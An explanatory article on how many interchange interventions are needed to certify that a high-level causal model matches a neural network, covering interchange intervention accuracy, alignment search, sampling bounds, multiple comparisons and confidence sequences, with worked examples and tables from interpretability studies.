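# How many interventions are needed to certify that a high-level model matches a network

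## What it means for a high-level model to match a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers with access to the network can read every activation and weight, but these numbers explain little on their own, because a large network has billions of weights and none are labeled. Mechanistic interpretability tries to describe such networks in terms a person can follow, often as a short algorithm. A researcher might propose that a network that adds three numbers first sums two of them, then adds the third.

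Correct answers cannot show that a network adds the first two numbers and then the third, since a network that starts with a different pair gives the same totals. The usual test therefore changes the network's internal activations. In a walk-through, the Stanford AI Lab runs such a network on 1, 3, 5 and replaces the activations that supposedly hold the first sum with the values they take on 4, 5, 6. If the description is right, the network should now output 9 + 5 = 14. One success is weak evidence, and how many swaps are needed, and which ones, depends first on what the description claims.

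### Causal models and the alignment map

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. An intervention replaces one or more of these rules with fixed values, and the downstream variables are then computed by their usual rules. Algorithms are causal models, and so are neural networks, whose activations are the variables and whose weights supply the rules. A high-level model is a small causal model that a researcher proposes as a description of what the network computes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed testing such descriptions by pairing the model's variables with network representations and intervening on both.

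The smallest useful example comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. The task is logical conjunction: output true if both inputs are true. In the high-level model, V1 copies the first input, V2 copies the second, and the output is "V1 and V2". The network codes true as 1 and false as 0 and has two hidden activations:

- H1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2
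- H2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.50·x2

It adds them, subtracts 1, and outputs true if the result is above zero. On all four possible inputs it is correct.

| Input | H1 | H2 | H1 + H2 − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (T,T) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| (T,F) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| (F,T) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| (F,F) | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

Comparing the two models requires an alignment map, which specifies which activations stand for which high-level variable. Here H1 stands for V1 and H2 for V2. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form, in which the map divides the network's variables into one group per high-level variable, plus a group of unaligned activations that stand for nothing, and translates the values in each aligned group into high-level values. For intermediate variables, the translation comes from ordinary runs. H1 is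 0.50 on (T,T) and 0.45 on (T,F), and V1 is true on both, so both numbers mean "true". Similarly, 0.05 and 0 mean "false". A value of 0.30 has no meaning because no input produces it.

### The interchange intervention

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a base input but sets some of its activations to the values they take on a source input. The researcher then makes the matching swap in the high-level model and compares the outputs. The example below uses base (F,T), source (T,F) and target V1.

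1. In the high-level model, the source makes V1 true and the base makes V2 true. With V1 from the source, the output is true.
2. The network's run on the source gives H1 = 0.45.
3. Its run on the base gives H2 = 0.50. The base's own H1, 0.05, drops out.
4. The network now computes 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, and outputs false.

The two disagree because the swap removes the leakage between H1 and H2. The table shows that on (T,T), the only input that should yield true, each hidden activation gets an extra 0.05 from the other input, and the sum clears the threshold by exactly 0.05. The network's correct behaviour therefore depends on this leakage, which the high-level model does not contain.

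Two target variables and 16 ordered pairs of inputs give 32 matched interventions. Six of them disagree, so the agreement rate is 26/32, or 81.25%. Four of the six produce exactly zero, which counts as false. A network that treated zero as true would behave identically on the four ordinary inputs but agree on 30/32 interventions, or 93.75%.

The 81.25% also overstates how well the network matches the high-level model. The high-level model outputs false in 24 of the 32 cases, so a network that always output false would score 75%. All six failures are among the eight cases where the right answer is true. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) criticizes agreement rates in general for not showing where in the input space the failures lie.

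Geiger and colleagues then used one training step to change the weights from 0.45 and 0.50 to about 0.501 and 0.551, with small changes to the output weights and the threshold. The new network agrees with the high-level model on all 32 interventions. It gives the same four outputs as the old network, so no test of ordinary behaviour could distinguish the two.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

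The share of matched interventions on which network and high-level model give the same output is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define it for a swap of k variables at once, each with its own source input. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|I|^{k+1}} \sum_{b,\,s_1,\dots,s_k \,\in\, I} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\tau(N(b;\, s_1,\dots,s_k)) = A(b;\, s_1,\dots,s_k)\,\big]$$

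I is the set of inputs, and b is the base input. N(b; s₁,…,sₖ) is the network's output on b after the activations aligned with the k chosen variables are replaced with their values from the k sources. A is the high-level model's output after the same swap, and τ translates network outputs into high-level ones. The bracket equals 1 if A equals the translated network output and 0 otherwise, so only outputs are compared.

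For the conjunction network and k = 1, the sum has 16 terms per target variable, of which three are zero. For k = 2, with V1 and V2 taken from different sources, it has 4³ = 64 terms, of which 12 are zero, so the rate is 81.25% in both cases.

The exponent k + 1 makes the definition slow to check. A task with 10,000 inputs has 10⁸ pairs for a swap of one variable and 10¹⁶ combinations for a swap of three. At a million interventions a second, the pairs take under two minutes and the combinations more than 300 years. A complete check is possible for small tasks. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that receives four shapes, each one of three kinds, and decides whether the first pair and the last pair are both matching or both mismatched. That makes 81 inputs, 81² = 6,561 choices of base and source for a swap of one equality variable, and 81³ = 531,441 for a swap of both, and they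 supply code that verifies the match. Nobody can compute the full sum for language models, so researchers average over a sample.

That change is easy to miss because the name stays the same. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama adds, defines IIA as the proportion of agreeing pairs in a dataset, so its value depends on how the dataset was assembled. The unit counted also varies. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, a pair of inputs counts as a success only if the swap works for every high-level variable. The conjunction network's six failures fall on six different ordered pairs, so by that count it scores 10/16, or 62.5%. Two published IIAs are comparable only if they count the same thing.

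### Searching for the alignment

A low IIA can also mean that the alignment map is wrong. Geiger and colleagues show this with a second conjunction network, whose weights rotate the input vector by 20 degrees:

- H1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
- H2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The network outputs true when H1 + H2 is above 1.8. If H1 is aligned to V1 and H2 to V2, the match fails on two of the 32 interventions. In one, the base is (F,T) and the source is (T,T). The swap gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs false where the high-level model outputs true. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees, however, gives new coordinates that are exactly the two inputs, and swaps along those coordinates always agree with the high-level model. The network therefore represents both variables, but along directions that combine H1 and H2.

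Distributed alignment search automates the hunt for such directions. It starts with a rotation matrix R over a layer's activations and assigns some of the rotated coordinates to each high-level variable. For each training example it does the following:

1. rotate the activations of the base and the source;
2. copy the assigned coordinates from source to base;
3. rotate back and let the network finish its run;
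4. compare the output with the high-level model's output under the same swap.

Gradient descent then changes R to reduce the error, while the network and the high-level model stay fixed. The standard method does not learn the number of coordinates per variable. Researchers have to search for it by hand, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes.

On a network trained for the equality task, Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 1.00 with a learned rotation, against 0.60 for the best result of a brute-force search over groups of neurons. But they measured these figures on the same interventions they used to fit the rotation, and reported the best of three runs. This result shows that a rotation exists which satisfies those interventions. Testing whether it also predicts the results of new ones requires interventions that were not used in the search.

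### Three claims behind one word

A researcher who says that a high-level model "matches" a network under a given alignment map may mean one of three things, and the number of tests needed depends on which one.

The strictest definition requires exact agreement on every intervention. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) state it for causal models in general in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, using a climate model as their example. Exact abstraction holds if, for every context and every allowed intervention, intervening on the detailed system and translating the outcome into high-level terms gives the same result as translating the intervention and running the simple model with it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses the same condition for networks, with IIA as a proposed measure of it.

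Whether a model matches under that definition depends on which interventions are allowed. Interchange interventions set activations only to values that some input produces, which excludes values such as H1 = 0.30. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls agreement on interchange interventions "interchange abstraction" and treats it as a weaker relation than the full one.

One counterexample refutes a claim that the model matches the network exactly, as the failing pair above does for the first conjunction network. Confirming such a claim is much harder because, without some further assumption about the network, a researcher who has seen the two agree in 31 of 32 cases cannot be certain that they agree in the last.

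Most published IIAs support a more modest claim, that disagreements are rare. "Rare" has no meaning until someone says how the interventions arise. The intervention distribution is the declared rule for drawing base inputs, source inputs and target variables, and the disagreement rate is one minus the true IIA under that rule. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes the dependence explicit. In one of his set-ups, a random mask decides which high-level variables to swap, each with probability p, and all swapped values come from one second input. Changing p from 0.1 to 0.5, he points out, changes the claim. The first conjunction network shows by how much, with every input equally likely:

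| Rule for drawing interventions | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|
| Swap each variable with probability 0.1, one source | 3.4% |
| Swap each variable with probability 0.5, one source | 9.4% |
| Swap exactly one variable, any ordered pair | 18.75% |
| The same, leaving out pairs where base and source are equal | 25% |
| Swap exactly one variable, only where the correct output is true | 75% |

The masks give low disagreement rates because they often swap nothing, or swap both variables and so reproduce an ordinary run on the source. Although every row describes the same weights, a researcher who wants to rule out a disagreement rate of 5% would be right to pass this network only under the first of the five rules.

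There are still good reasons to average. Beckers and colleagues observe that an abstraction is often meant to leave out rare low-level cases. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't mean for one corner to be superheated and the rest frozen so that the mean is 70°F. As a compromise, Beckers and colleagues' measure averages over the low-level ways to carry out each high-level intervention, then takes the worst of those averages. For single-variable swaps in the conjunction network, with all inputs equally likely, the worst intervention is setting either variable to true, which fails in three of eight cases.

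Here, to certify means to establish a stated claim under stated assumptions, with a stated error probability that may be zero. Random sampling suits claims about a rate. The number of interventions it needs depends on ε, the disagreement rate that the test should rule out, and δ, the probability that the procedure certifies a false claim.

The remaining claim is that the two models agree to within a fixed margin on every intervention in a stated family. Beckers and colleagues define the worst-case version, in which the distance between the results of the two routes may never exceed a bound. A bound of zero requires exact agreement. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a related guarantee for all admissible interventions that depart from the observed state by no more than a set amount. For continuous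 variables, agreement holds to within a tolerance.

The first conjunction network passes a test of this kind. If the error is the distance by which its raw sum misses the correct side of the threshold, no single-variable interchange intervention produces an error above 0.05. The same network therefore satisfies the tolerance claim at 0.05 but fails the exact claim, with a disagreement rate of 18.75% when the rule is to swap one variable. A tolerance helps only when outputs can be wrong by degrees. For a yes-or-no output, a tolerance claim is equivalent to an exact claim about the same family of interventions.

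Random tests alone cannot establish that a claim holds without exception, however wide the margin, because they may miss the one intervention that violates it. Khanzadeh and colleagues make up for the missing tests by assuming that the true system is on the list of candidate models from the start. Given that assumption, a limited number of well-chosen interventions can cover the whole family of candidates.

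## What a number of random tests guarantees

In the simplest design, a researcher fixes the high-level model, the alignment map, the intervention distribution and the number of tests, n, before testing begins. The researcher then draws n interventions independently, runs them all and counts the disagreements.

### When every test agrees

Suppose the true disagreement rate is ε or more. One random test then agrees with probability at most 1 − ε, and n independent tests all agree with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. A researcher who certifies "the disagreement rate is below ε" only after n agreements in n tests keeps the risk of a false certificate at or below δ if

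$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le \delta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

This is the zero-failure rule. For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the rule requires about 3/ε tests. Ruling out a disagreement rate of 1% takes 299 tests.

The first conjunction network has a disagreement rate of 18.75% on single-variable swaps, so 15 random tests are enough to detect the mismatch with 95% probability. With the random mask that lowers the rate to 3.4%, reaching the same probability takes 88 tests.

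δ limits the chance that a bad model passes the tests. The chance that a certified model is wrong can be much higher, because it also depends on how many bad models researchers propose. Suppose 90% of the high-level models they propose disagree with their networks at a rate of exactly 1%, and the other 10% match perfectly. The 299-test rule passes all of the perfect models and about 5% of the rest, so about 31% of the certified models would be wrong.

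### When some tests fail

The zero-failure rule has nothing to offer after a single disagreement. A more general tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which Asiaee applies to IIA. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured rate lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true one. To get a margin of error of ε on either side, a researcher needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ε is the margin of error, where in the zero-failure rule it was the rate to rule out. At δ = 0.05 the two formulas give very different numbers:

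| ε | Zero-failure rule | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 185 |
| 1% | 299 | 18,445 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,844,440 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 1.8 trillion |

At 100 interventions a second, the bottom row means a bit over eight hours for the zero-failure rule and almost 600 years for Hoeffding.

Hoeffding's formula requires so many tests because it holds for every possible disagreement rate, including 50%, where samples fluctuate most. The measured rate fluctuates much less when disagreements are rare, but the formula doesn't account for this. It is the right formula for planning a study whose IIA could turn out to be anything, but it requires more tests than necessary to certify a very high IIA.

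Exact binomial intervals, which Asiaee mentions as an option for yes-or-no scores, avoid the waste. After k failures in n tests, the upper limit is the disagreement rate p at which k or fewer failures would have probability exactly δ:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = \delta$$

With k = 0 this is the zero-failure rule again. Each failure that a researcher decides in advance to tolerate raises the number of tests needed to rule out 1%:

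| Failures allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests needed (ε = 1%, δ = 0.05) | 299 | 473 | 628 | 1,049 |

The number of allowed failures has to be set before testing starts. Someone who plans 299 tests, sees a failure and continues to 473 has looked at the data twice, which raises the true δ.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* measured an IIA of 98.7% for one variable in its weekday task, or about seven failures in 512 test pairs. If the pairs were independent, the exact method would rule out disagreement rates above about 2.6%, while the one-sided Hoeffding bound would only rule out rates above 6.7%.

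### Why random testing cannot beat 1/ε

Better statistics can reduce the number of tests from 18,445 to 299, but not much below that. Suppose one network agrees with the high-level model on every intervention, and another differs from it only on a set of interventions with total probability ε, where it always disagrees with the model. Both networks give the same results until a test lands in that set, and n random tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. So any procedure that always certifies the perfect network also certifies the flawed one with at least that probability. To keep the probability of certifying the flawed network below δ, the procedure needs as many tests as the zero-failure rule.

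Allowing the procedure to wrongly reject a perfect network barely reduces the number of tests needed. If it does so with probability β, it certifies the flawed network with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ − β. With β and δ both at 5%, ruling out ε = 1% still takes at least 230 tests.

The argument applies to anyone who draws tests from the declared distribution without knowing where the failures are. A tester who knows where to look can need far fewer tests. In the first conjunction network, where 75% of the swaps whose correct output is "true" fail, three random tests from that group find at least one failure with 98% probability. But someone who knows the intervention distribution can train a network to fail only on interventions that random tests almost never include.

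### A million pairs from a thousand inputs

Researchers usually build many pairs of base and source inputs from a smaller pool. A thousand inputs, for example, give a million ordered pairs. If the claim is only about those thousand inputs, testing every pair settles it, and the formulas above apply to a random sample of the pairs. But researchers usually want to make a claim about the distribution the inputs were sampled from, and in that case two pairs that share an input are not independent tests.

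Hoeffding's bound for averages over pairs applies even when the pairs share inputs. Shuffling the thousand inputs and pairing the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on gives 500 independent pairs, since no two share an input. The average over all pairs of different inputs equals the average of this 500-pair result over every possible shuffle, and Hoeffding showed that this averaging never weakens the bound. The full set of pairs therefore has the same guarantee as 500 independent tests. At δ = 0.05, the margin of error is 6.1 percentage points, compared with 0.14 points for a million independent tests.

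In the worst case, the million pairs formed from a thousand inputs give no more evidence than 500 independent tests. Suppose the network stores a variable in a different place for a few unusual inputs, which make up a share b of the distribution, and that a swap fails whenever the base or the source is unusual. The disagreement rate is then ε = 1 − (1 − b)², or roughly 2b. Every pair agrees if none of the thousand inputs is unusual, which happens with probability (1 − b)¹⁰⁰⁰ = (1 − ε)⁵⁰⁰. So if every pair agrees, the researcher can rule out disagreement rates above about 0.6%, whereas a million independent agreements would rule out rates above 0.0003%. If failures depend on the base input alone, the pairs give as much evidence as a thousand independent tests.

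Many studies generate prompts by filling names or numbers into a few fixed sentences, which gives a weaker guarantee than the same number of independent prompts. Suppose ten templates yield a hundred prompts each, and base and source always share a template. Survey statisticians calculate the effective sample size by dividing the actual size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With ρ = 0.1, the thousand prompts are equivalent to about 92 independent ones. With ρ = 1, when a template either always works or always fails, they are equivalent to ten. If all ten templates pass, a researcher can rule out only failure rates above 26% among templates in general, at 95% confidence. To rule out failure rates above 1% in this worst case, a researcher needs 299 templates that all pass, however many prompts each one yields.

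The weekday task in *Arithmetic in the Wild* is an extreme case. One template, seven days and fourteen offsets make 98 prompts, and the study keeps the 70 (71.4%) that Llama answers correctly. It draws 4,096 pairs from these prompts, which form only 4,900 ordered pairs. That is plenty of data about the 70 prompts, but it covers only one template, while a claim about how Llama adds days would have to hold under any wording.

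Some recent work counts samples more carefully. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) counts each unique matched pair of inputs as one unit, however often the experiment runs it, and gives no sampling interval for a condition with only one such pair. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) has 6,000 answers, but they come from only 20 secret words and a shared set of prompts, so it resamples words and prompts together and recomputes its comparisons. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in language models that call tools, resamples whole families of scenarios 10,000 times and notes that these draws add no new scenarios.

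### Choosing among alignments

These guarantees assume that the researcher fixed the alignment map before testing it. In practice, researchers search through many candidate maps, and the search tends to select ones that pass by luck. An alignment with a true disagreement rate of 1% has a 4.95% chance of passing 299 random tests. Out of a million such alignments, about 49,500 should pass.

The standard repair, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide δ by the number of candidates, K. The chance that at least one false candidate passes is at most K(1 − ε)ⁿ, even if the candidates' results are correlated, so the zero-failure rule becomes

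$$n \gtrsim \frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

For a million candidates, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,680 tests per candidate. That number grows with the logarithm of K, so it stays modest even for enormous searches. Geiger and colleagues, who introduced distributed alignment search, give the worst case of a brute-force search in the language model BERT as every choice of 32 activations out of 768. That is about 4 × 10⁵⁶ candidates, but each would need only about 13,300 tests. The practical limit is the computing time needed to test every candidate. Even a million candidates at 1,680 tests each take 1.68 billion runs.

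A learned rotation has infinitely many rivals, because its entries can vary continuously, and ln(K/δ) is then infinite. There are two ways out.

One is to fit the rotation on one set of interventions, freeze it and test it on new ones. Since the new interventions played no part in choosing the rotation, K is 1 again and 299 tests suffice, however large the search was. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses this design to look for the carry digit in a model's arithmetic. It fits rotations on 1,024 pairs, chooses among three random starting points on another 256, and tests the chosen rotation on 64 held-out pairs. The held-out IIAs for two versions of the model are 1.6% and 12.5%, or one and eight successes. Sixty-four tests are very few for certifying a match, but they are enough to reject one, because the exact 95% interval around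 12.5% runs from about 6% to 23%.

Test data are no longer fresh once they have been used to make a choice. *Arithmetic in the Wild* tries up to 8 or 16 subspace sizes per task and keeps the one with the best IIA on the test pairs. With 512 independent tests, correcting for 16 candidates would widen Hoeffding's margin only from 6.0 to 7.9 points. The data split matters more. The study splits the pairs at random into 3,584 for training and 512 for testing, but in the weekday task both sets draw on the same 70 prompts. If the sampling allowed repeats, about half of the test pairs also occurred in training. Holding out whole prompts would be a stricter test of whether the rotation works on inputs it was not fitted to.

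The other option is a capacity bound, which limits how flexible the family of rotations can be. Because a computer stores each number in finitely many bits, there are finitely many candidates, and the formula for K candidates gives a crude bound. An eight-dimensional subspace of Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations takes 32,768 numbers. At 16 bits each, they have 2^524,288 possible settings. The formula then requires about 36 million agreeing training interventions to rule out a 1% disagreement rate, about ten thousand times as many as the weekday task used.

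The bounds are sharper if two alignments that pass and fail the same tests count as one candidate. These bounds usually use the VC dimension d, the largest number of tests on which the family can produce every possible pattern of passes and failures. The number of tests needed then grows roughly as (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. For alignment search, d is hard to calculate because it depends on the network as well as the rotation. Using fresh data is far easier when a researcher can generate new inputs, as with almost any template task.

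An experiment by Geiger and colleagues shows why capacity matters. They searched for rotations in random, untrained networks, which solved the equality task only at chance level. In small networks, the search could not raise the IIA. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, the IIA rose because the search had more random structure to exploit.

### Do findings survive new data?

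An interval describes how much a measured rate would vary from sample to sample. Researchers can also check this directly by redrawing the data and repeating the whole analysis, including the search. The largest studies of this kind concern circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that supposedly carry out a task. Proposing a circuit is a different kind of claim from proposing an alignment map, but researchers find both by intervening on activations and averaging over a sample of inputs.

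Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested three language models on three standard tasks, such as choosing which of two names completes a sentence. They drew 100 new datasets from each original one by sampling with replacement (the bootstrap) and used each one to search for a circuit. They compared the circuits in pairs, dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either.

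| How the data changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New data from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full network. Resampling old data does more damage than drawing new data. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original examples, some of them repeated, so it behaves like a smaller dataset.

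The averages combine results that differ widely by model and task. Under the bootstrap, GPT-2 small, an old and small model, had an overlap of 0.67 on the name task and 1.00 on subject–verb agreement. Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model, had an overlap of 0.39 on the name task. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. One of the eight combinations of model and task for which they give bootstrap results meets this standard.

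They attribute the problem partly to variation in each connection's effect across inputs. The standard deviation is about half the mean even when they compute the effect exactly, and popular approximations push it above the mean. The search ranks thousands of these noisy averages and applies a cutoff, so small changes in the data can add or remove many connections. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also describes circuits that change substantially when researchers use different examples of the same concept.

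More data would reduce this kind of instability but would do little about the effects of the researcher's own choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured those effects for GPT-2 small on the name task. He ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. He turned each circuit into a standard statement of the sort a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two randomly chosen settings gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behavior in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. Fixing how the analysis scores a circuit reduced the 73.2% to 59.4%. Fixing which prompts the analysis sampled reduced it only to 73.1%, but the other settings still varied, so this doesn't measure how much the prompts matter on their own. Mahale studied one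 model and one task, and he doesn't claim the result extends further.

The results of interchange interventions seem to vary less when the researcher doesn't search again each time. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) first measured its effects with 50 pairs per setting and later with 100. The median change in the peak effect, measured as a difference between two probabilities, was 0.010. Of 119 statistical tests for a difference, 5 were significant, about as many as chance would produce. An average over a fixed set of interventions settles quickly, while the top result of a large search may keep changing. But this check could not have found rare failures, because even 100 agreements out of 100 are compatible with a disagreement rate of 3%.

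*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, proposes that researchers routinely report how closely their results agree across random seeds and how sensitive they are to reasonable changes in settings.

### How many interventions researchers run

The test sets in these studies range from dozens of interventions to thousands. The table shows the strongest guarantee each could give if its tests were independent and were not used to select the alignment, with δ = 0.05.

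| Study | Test interventions | Rate ruled out if all agree | Hoeffding margin | Interval reported with the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* | 64 | 4.6% | ±17.0 points | No |
| *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* | up to 100 per setting | 3.0% | ±13.6 points | Yes, bootstrap |
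| *Arithmetic in the Wild* | 512 | 0.6% | ±6.0 points | No |
| Geiger and colleagues, language task | 1,000 to 1,920 | 0.3% to 0.16% | ±4.3 to ±3.1 points | No |
| Asiaee, image classifier | 5,000 | 0.06% | ±1.9 points | Yes, valid under repeated checks |
| Geiger and colleagues, equality task | 19,200 | 0.016% | ±1.0 points | No |

The entries for Geiger and colleagues refer to the test sets they built. They plot accuracy on these sets only in their supplement. Their headline IIAs come from the training interventions (640,000 for the equality task), which the entries don't include.

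Most of these samples are large enough to rule out a disagreement rate of 1%, provided that every test agrees. None is large enough to rule out a rate of one in ten thousand, which would take about 30,000 tests that all agree. *Arithmetic in the Wild* and the study of spatial binding keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so their samples contain no evidence about whether the high-level model describes the network when the network makes a mistake.

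## Tests that are monitored or steered while they run

The guarantees for a planned sample hold only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance and looks at the results once. In practice, people watch the agreement rate as it comes in, stop when it looks settled, and look for more failures like the ones they have just seen. Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* lets a researcher check the results after every test and choose later tests based on earlier ones, while keeping the probability of a false certificate at or below δ. This requires more tests than a planned sample does.

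### Why stopping early breaks the guarantee

A researcher who wants to rule out a disagreement rate of 1% might start with the 299-test plan, which allows no failures. If the model doesn't pass, the researcher continues to 473 tests, allowing one failure, and then to 628, allowing two. A model with a disagreement rate of exactly 1% would pass each plan on its own only 5% of the time, but it would pass at least one of the three 9.3% of the time.

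Checking the data more often produces more false positives if researchers stop at the first significant result. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulated a school trial in which the treatment had no effect and the researchers checked the data after every ten pupils per group, up to 1,000. Stopping at the first result with p < 0.05 gave a false positive in 37.6% of trials, compared with 5.1% for a single test at the end. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found similar rates, about 35% and 38%, in simulated survey experiments. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that, in most typical situations, someone who keeps checking ordinary p-values with no limit on the sample size will eventually reject a true hypothesis with probability 1.

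### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one computed after each test, that all contain the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The researcher can therefore stop after any test, for any reason, and the latest interval will still contain the true value with at least that probability. The idea dates back to at least 1967, according to *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018).

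Asiaee's simplest version divides δ among all the moments at which the researcher might look. The interval after n tests gets the share

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

and its margin of error is Hoeffding's fixed-sample margin with δₙ in place of δ:

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so the shares add up to exactly δ. The chance that any interval misses the true rate is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most δ however long the testing goes on.

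After 5,000 tests, with δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if the sample size had been fixed in advance. Part of the difference comes from this way of dividing δ. A formula by Howard and colleagues, rescaled to scores between 0 and 1, gives about 3.0 points at the same sample size.

A larger problem is that the margin, like Hoeffding's, is the same however rarely the tests fail. Even if every test agrees, this sequence needs 889 tests to rule out a disagreement rate of 10%, while the zero-failure rule needs 29.

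### Betting against a disagreement rate

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed intervals that avoid most of this waste. Imagine a gambler who doubts that the disagreement rate is some value m. She starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each test before seeing its result. If Bₜ is 1 when test t disagrees and 0 when it agrees, her capital after n tests is

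$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_t\,(B_t - m)\big)$$

where λₜ is her bet, which is negative if she expects agreement.

If m is the true rate, Bₜ − m averages zero, so no strategy can give her an expected profit. Her chance of ever reaching a capital of 20 is therefore at most 1/20. If it were higher, she could quit on reaching 20 and come out ahead on average. This is Ville's inequality, and it holds however often anyone looks at her capital. The researcher runs one such game for every candidate value of m and discards a value when the capital against it reaches 1/δ. The remaining values form a confidence sequence.

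Suppose the researcher wants to rule out a rate of 10% at δ = 0.05, and every test agrees. Asiaee caps the bets at 1/2 in either direction. At the cap, each agreement multiplies the capital by 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05, and 1.05⁶² is just over 20, so 62 tests would be enough. Asiaee reports 64 because his rule starts the bets at zero and reaches the cap only on the fourth test.

Without the cap, the gambler could bet up to the limit of the allowed range, λ = −1/(1 − m). Each agreement would then multiply her capital by 1/0.9, and she would reach 20 after 29 tests without a disagreement, as in the zero-failure rule. But a single disagreement would leave her with nothing to bet. With the cap, a disagreement multiplies her capital by 0.55, which about 12 further agreements make up for. The cap roughly doubles the number of tests, but the researcher no longer has to decide beforehand how many failures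 to allow.

| Rate to rule out, if every test agrees | Exact test, planned in advance | Betting, bets capped at 1/2 | Hoeffding sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 64 | 889 |
| 5% | 59 | 125 | 4,172 |
| 1% | 299 | about 610 | about 139,000 |

Asiaee's main result is that betting cuts the number of interventions needed for certification by a factor of 10 to 30 compared with the Hoeffding sequence. But when nothing fails, betting needs about twice as many interventions as an exact test of a planned size. The school-trial simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* shows a similar loss. When the treatment worked, a method of this family had detected the effect in 21% of trials by the time each group had 200 pupils, while a single test planned at that size would have detected it in 52%.

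### Certifying reduced versions of a digit classifier

Asiaee's main experiment uses a small network that recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with over 98% accuracy. Its second hidden layer has 512 units. The "high-level models" in this experiment are smaller versions of the same network, which keep only some of those units. They are not algorithms that a person could read. Each retained unit counts as a high-level variable, and Asiaee made the reductions in four ways:

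- hard pruning, which sets the removed units to zero;
- affine replacement, which approximates the removed units by linear formulas in the retained ones;
- variance-based pruning, which removes the units whose activations vary least;
- random pruning.

Each test draws two images and swaps each retained unit's value, with probability p, for its value on the second image. It then compares the digits that the full and reduced networks predict. The table gives the IIA at two swap probabilities and the number of tests needed to certify an IIA of at least 90% at the lower probability.

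| Reduction | Units kept | IIA, p = 0.5 | IIA, p = 0.1 | Tests, betting (p = 0.1) | Tests, Hoeffding (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine replacement | 64 | 46.2% | 92.9% | 1,813 | over 10,000 |
| Affine replacement | 128 | 48.3% | 95.6% | 131 | 3,393 |
| Affine replacement | 256 | 55.9% | 98.4% | 93 | 1,219 |
| Variance-based | 64 | 36.4% | 63.3% | not certified | not certified |
| Variance-based | 128 | 49.3% | 91.7% | 4,725 | over 10,000 |
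| Variance-based | 256 | 68.9% | 99.0% | 64 | 1,141 |
| Random | 256 | 52.1% | 95.4% | 249 | 3,549 |

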